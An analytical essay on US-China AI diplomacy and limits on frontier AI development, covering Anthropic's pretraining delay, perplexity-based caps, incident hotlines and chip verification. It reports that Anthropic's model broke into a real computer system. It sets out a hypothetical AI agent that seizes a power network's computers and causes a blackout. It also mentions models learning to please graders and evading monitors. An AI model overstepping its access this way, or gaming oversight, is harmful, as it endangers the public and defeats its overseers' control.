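Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026).

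Both descriptions can be accurate. Suppose Anthropic would have reached some dangerous capability on day 300 and its closest competitor on day 303. A six-week delay moves Anthropic to day 342, but the competitor still reaches the capability on day 303. The delay sets Anthropic back a lot but gives the world only three more days before the capability exists. Anthropic loses less than six weeks of progress, because its smaller experiments continue during the delay.

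The estimate leaves out how Anthropic uses the six weeks. If Anthropic uses them to make the model harder to steal and easier to control, the delay makes the model less dangerous even if the capability arrives almost as soon. An assessment should therefore track both when a capability arrives and how well its owner can control it. Control is harder to assess because Anthropic hasn't published a measurable security or alignment target for the delay.

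In the example, the world would gain the full six weeks if every company that could get there first also waited. All the leading companies are American, so the US government could in principle arrange this without China. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of the lead that Amodei describes. AISI measured a smaller lead in hacking ability, finding that the open Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. By that measure, a shared delay would use up between a fifth and a third of the lead. The US would still be ahead after one such delay, but repeating it several times might put China ahead.

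On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, suggested that all the leading AI companies agree how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested setting the limit in terms of *perplexity*, an idea from Pachocki. Perplexity restates a model's pretraining loss as a number of choices. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is equal to that of a choice among four equally likely options. The measure requires little computation and, unlike most test scores, doesn't soon reach a maximum.

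Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company near the limit could, for instance, make its model look weaker than it was by leaving out training data that resembles the agreed text. Kaplan also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

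OpenAI's record supports Kaplan, since a limit based on perplexity would have treated GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2 as nearly the same model. Pushing companies towards reinforcement learning could also make oversight harder, because that is when models learn to please a grader. A limit that combined perplexity with tests of hacking, AI research and evasion of monitors would be harder to game. But it would need tests on which the best models don't already get top scores, and Anthropic had run short of those by February.

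## Judging the agreements between Washington and Beijing

If only American companies accepted a limit on AI, Chinese companies could exceed it, so a lasting limit would eventually need Beijing's agreement. The two governments haven't agreed on a limit, but at five meetings since May 2024 they have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people in charge of certain military decisions. Both have published parts of these agreements, but other parts are known only from officials' remarks. An assessor should distinguish the published text from the remarks, because a government can back away from one official's remark more easily than from its own text.

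| Meeting | In published texts | Only in officials' remarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint text | |
| Lima, November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI in the American list of results | A Chinese spokesperson's announcement of a government dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents deserve a warning |
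| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call for human control, in the Chinese account | "Guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions |

In Geneva, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. No second round followed before Biden left office. The Lima understanding did not require either country to stop anything it was known to be doing.

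The White House's account of the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths, but not AI. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Later events confirmed this agreement, which a reader of the American text alone would have missed.

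### "SI" and "AI"

In September both governments published nearly matching texts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the clauses together, showing smaller differences. The American text says the countries have already "established" the dialogue and will hold the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese text says they "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue and will hold the exchange "in" November.

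The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The term doesn't appear in the Chinese text. The difference is harmless as long as American officials use "SI" for all AI. But if a later administration returned to researchers' narrower meaning, it could argue that an ordinary AI agent that broke into a power station hadn't caused an "SI incident". A short list of example incidents in both languages would remove the problem.

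The Chinese text also includes a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If drones started shooting at each other near Taiwan, this memorandum could matter more than the AI channel, because military officers would have to stop the drones.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

The Shenzhen results are less clear. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails" instead, and adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more, prevent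 AI risks and keep AI under human control. It records what Xi asked for but doesn't establish that Trump agreed.

Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

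A rule covering any military decision would forbid the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles, and neither navy will give up those guns. But if the rule covered only the launch of major operations, it would have allowed the strike on Minab, because people approved the targets. A useful text would have to specify which weapons may fire without human approval and when they must stop and wait for it.

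Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, including for chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Estimates that treat rented computing power as unlimited are therefore out of date. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will also draw up an action plan for their wider relationship. Either the summit or the action plan would be a good place to put what Bessent described in writing.

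### What older hotlines achieved

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a letter between the leaders could take half a day to arrive, so in 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct teleprinter line for written messages. When Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the fighting. Soviet ships nearby could watch the aircraft and check whether this was true.

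A less famous agreement, between Washington and Moscow, is closer to what an AI channel needs. In 1971 the two governments promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, so officials knew which events they had to report. In 1987 they agreed to open centres that were staffed around the clock and also handled routine notices. Under New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, they exchanged about 25,000 notices in 12 years, or roughly six a day, which gave staff on each side constant practice. When relations collapsed in 2023, Russia stopped sending most of these notices but continued to announce its missile launches.

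A government can receive a warning and still fail to get it to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but nobody passed the message to the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time.

Crisis communication between the United States and China has a poor record. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to take their calls. The two militaries have had a telephone link since 2008 and agreed in 2015 on how to use it in a crisis, yet China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of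 Representatives, had visited Taiwan. American officials say that their Chinese counterparts compare such lines to seat belts for speeding drivers, because the lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which Beijing wants them to stop doing.

That reasoning applies less to AI accidents, since a blackout in Shanghai doesn't help China keep American ships away. But the military record suggests that China may suspend the AI channel during a dispute about something else, when the two countries would need it most.

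There is also a precedent in cyberspace. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking, and they set up a hotline for complaints. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen by the following year, though the decline had started before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

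### Testing the incident channel

An alert agreement first needs to define what triggers a warning. In September Bessent proposed that each country report AI incidents serious enough to be national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Officials in a hurry could argue for hours about whether an incident qualifies. They could argue less if the triggers were measurable, such as an AI agent entering the controls of a power station, a blackout that affects 100,000 people, or the theft of a frontier model. Bessent later spoke of each side warning about incidents involving "its models", which leaves a gap for models that anyone can download. If criminals in a third country use a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing may know nothing about it.

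The channel also needs people to answer alerts. Public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the earlier dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trade negotiators now do most of the coordination. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this has a practical advantage because the trade teams meet often and know each other. But trade negotiators don't run cyber defence centres, and a tariff dispute could stop communication through the channel.

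The speed of a warning depends mostly on how soon anyone notices the problem. Anthropic took seven months to discover that its model had broken into a real computer system in January. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing until August, even with a perfect hotline.

The governments would also have to decide what they may share. Engineers trying to stop an attack need technical detail in a warning, but the rival can use that detail to learn how to attack. The encryption weaknesses that American companies found this year are an extreme case. If Washington had told Beijing which algorithms were affected, Chinese defenders would have known which ones to replace, but Chinese spies could have used the same list to decide what to study.

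Finally, the receiver needs a reason to believe the warning. In 1962 a Soviet intelligence officer, Georgi Bolshakov, passed the Kennedy administration private assurances that Moscow was sending no offensive missiles to Cuba, when the missiles were already on their way. After that, Bolshakov was of little use as a messenger. A guilty government has as much reason as an innocent one to call an attack an accident, so the claim alone should do little to persuade the receiver. A sender is more believable if it hands over records, shuts down the system responsible, or does something else that the receiver can observe and that an attacker would avoid.

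The channel wouldn't have helped with the 2025 espionage campaign, because a government doesn't warn the targets of its own spies. It also wouldn't have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship, because the Americans didn't know that their AI had made a mistake.

### A blackout in eastern China

Suppose an American company's AI agent is looking for spare computers to run its experiments on. It gets into the network of a Chinese power company and shuts down equipment that it takes to be idle, which cuts off electricity to three million people. The times below are invented.

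| Hours after the blackout | What happens | Where the channel fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The power goes out | The American company doesn't know that its agent is responsible |
| 3 | Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to an American data centre | Neither government has said whether the channel also carries questions |
| 4 | Chinese leaders meet to discuss a response | The officials who know the channel may not be in the room |
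| 10 | The company finds the agent's records and stops it | No federal rule makes it call Washington at once |
| 16 | The company's lawyers approve the call | American officials still have to agree on what to reveal |
| 20 | Washington sends a warning | Chinese leaders have had 16 hours to decide without it |

California's law wouldn't help much. It requires developers to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

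Sending the message takes about a minute, so better equipment would save almost no time. If the company had to call the government within an hour of finding the problem, and officials could send a short first message within another hour, the warning would arrive after 12 hours instead of 20. Letting Beijing ask about the problem would help more. At hour 3, Chinese investigators could send the network addresses they had found, and the company might confirm the cause and stop its agent by hour 5. In a related proposal in September, OpenAI called for secure channels that power companies and other critical services could use to share information about threats with governments, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

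Chinese officials would still have to decide whether the company's agent got into the power network by accident. The agent's records would be the best evidence, but they would also reveal how the agent works and how it got in. American agencies might prefer to keep that secret, but withholding the records would make them look guilty.

If a Chinese AI agent blacked out part of Texas instead, Americans would have even more reason for suspicion, because they already accuse the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon of preparing such attacks. If somebody had downloaded the model and run it privately, there might be no company with records to share.

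### What stronger limits would need

A warning system can work without inspections, but a limit on AI development won't last long unless each side can check that the other is keeping to it. These checks could cover chips, data centers and training runs.

Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start there and register every new one. Checking declared chips is then fairly cheap. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them somewhere else. Inspectors who look for 300 chips chosen at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing:

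*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95*

Undeclared chips are the weak point in these agreements. Chips worth $3 billion reportedly reached China illegally through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, roughly as many as Epoch AI thinks Huawei has installed at Horinger.

Satellites can find the largest data centres, but small ones don't stand out. Including cooling, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips use about 14 megawatts, or 0.06 percent of China's data-centre capacity. A cheat could also divide the chips among several buildings. To find the chips, inspectors would need electricity records, purchase records and people willing to inform on their employers.

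Would 10,000 hidden chips matter? Suppose an agreement limits any training run to 10²⁶ operations. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real run:

*10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 289 days*

A secret site of that size would therefore need more than nine months to reach the limit. A site with 100,000 chips would need 29 days but would be much harder to hide.

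Inspectors also need to know what declared chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally store a coded fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later show inspectors how the training run produced those fingerprints, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to check this account. They would not have to take the model away, but they would need secure access to it. The method suits one large training run better than the many smaller jobs in which a model learns from rewards or helps with research.

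A fixed limit on computing power also gets weaker with time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after two years a training run at the limit can produce a model that would once have needed four times as much computing power. The governments would have to keep negotiating lower limits.

Distrust is an obstacle even when the technology works. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "backdoor", while American lawmakers wanted chips to report their location. Spies could also use a chip's ability to send data to inspectors, so both countries would have to examine the design and probably build parts of the equipment together.

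Verification can be imperfect as long as it exposes cheating before the cheater gains enough to matter. If the United States were eight months ahead and both countries agreed to a two-month pause in AI development, China could cut the lead to six months by secretly continuing. If AI had tripled the speed of Chinese research, China could cut the lead to two months, measured at the old pace. Inspections that are good enough today may therefore be too slow once AI does most of the research.

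### Four ways to manage the race

| Proposal | Danger it reduces most | Main cost | Checking it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow technical exchange | Misuse, and to some extent loss of control | Some test methods could help a rival build dangerous abilities | Very little |
| Talks on pacing development | Loss of control | Part of the lead, if the other side cheats | Chip counts and checks on large training runs |
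| Moratorium | Loss of control, and war over who gets superintelligence | Benefits of AI that people would have to wait for | The strictest |
| RAND's rideout plan | Being overtaken, and preventive attack | Large spending on protection | None |

The *technical exchange* that Brookings favours is closest to what the governments already plan. According to The Straits Times, Bessent expects the two sides to share good ways of testing advanced models before release. They could begin by running the same harmless test on their own models and finding out why their results differed. Explaining how to tell when a model is hiding something is fairly safe, but sharing the best test for hacking ability is riskier because a developer can train a model on it. An exchange would do little to reduce haste, since it doesn't require either side to slow down.

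The Center for American Progress proposes talks about the *pace* of development. These would address haste directly and fit American AI companies' proposals to limit themselves. They would also run into the dispute over how to measure capability, and Washington and Beijing trust each other less than OpenAI and Anthropic do. A trial pause of a few weeks would be a sensible start. Neither government currently wants this. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both have an interest in avoiding catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

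A *moratorium* would stop the development of more powerful AI until people knew how to control it. MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training runs and tracks chips. If its members complied, the treaty would do more than any other proposal to prevent loss of control. But a country that cheated undetected would also gain more under a moratorium than under any other proposal, because it alone would still be developing more powerful AI. The treaty would also delay useful discoveries, for instance in medicine, and preserve the American lead, so China would want something in return, probably chips. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, kept controls on chips out of the September talks.

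Frelinger and Mueller's *rideout* plan would make the United States better able to withstand a rival's sudden advances, and it doesn't need China's consent. Spending on it would be useful even if no such advance came, because better defences also stop ordinary hackers. But the plan does little about loss of control over AI, and a country that looks safe from retaliation may alarm its rival.

The proposals can be combined. Resilience and a technical exchange can start now because neither depends on trust. A chip register would take years to build and would be necessary for any serious limit, so it makes sense to start building it before the governments decide whether they want a limit. The political barrier is high. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. An agreement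 between two governments wouldn't have to create a global authority, but inspectors in American data centres would probably meet the same objection.

### Whether talking helps the side that is behind

Critics of such talks say they help whichever country is behind by giving it time and information and giving the leader a reason to slow down. Bessent believes China agreed to talk because it trails. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators say Washington wanted the talks because it fears that Beijing is gaining the advantage. Both could be right that fear of losing leads a government to talk, even though they disagree about who is losing.

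The critics' best historical example is the 1972 ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had already given up its own weapons. An unverified limit on AI would invite the same behaviour, because software is even easier to hide than a laboratory.

This is a strong argument against limits without verification, but a weak one against the talks held so far. Neither government has promised to hold anything back, so there is no limit to cheat on. Nor have the talks won China better access to chips. Washington tightened its controls in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that the dialogue gives Washington insight into China's advances and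 vulnerabilities. China presumably learns something too, but the side that knows less about the other gains more from an exchange. That side may well be the United States, because American companies publish so much about their own safety problems.

Talks could still do harm by making people feel safer than they are. An official who can point to a hotline may find it easier to put off rules for companies or repairs to the power grid. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, or send vague warnings to find out how much its rival knows. An assessor can look for signs of such misuse if the governments publish at least the number of messages they send. Regular reports of minor incidents from both sides would be a good sign. If one country reported accidents for a year and the other reported none, the second would probably not be taking part.
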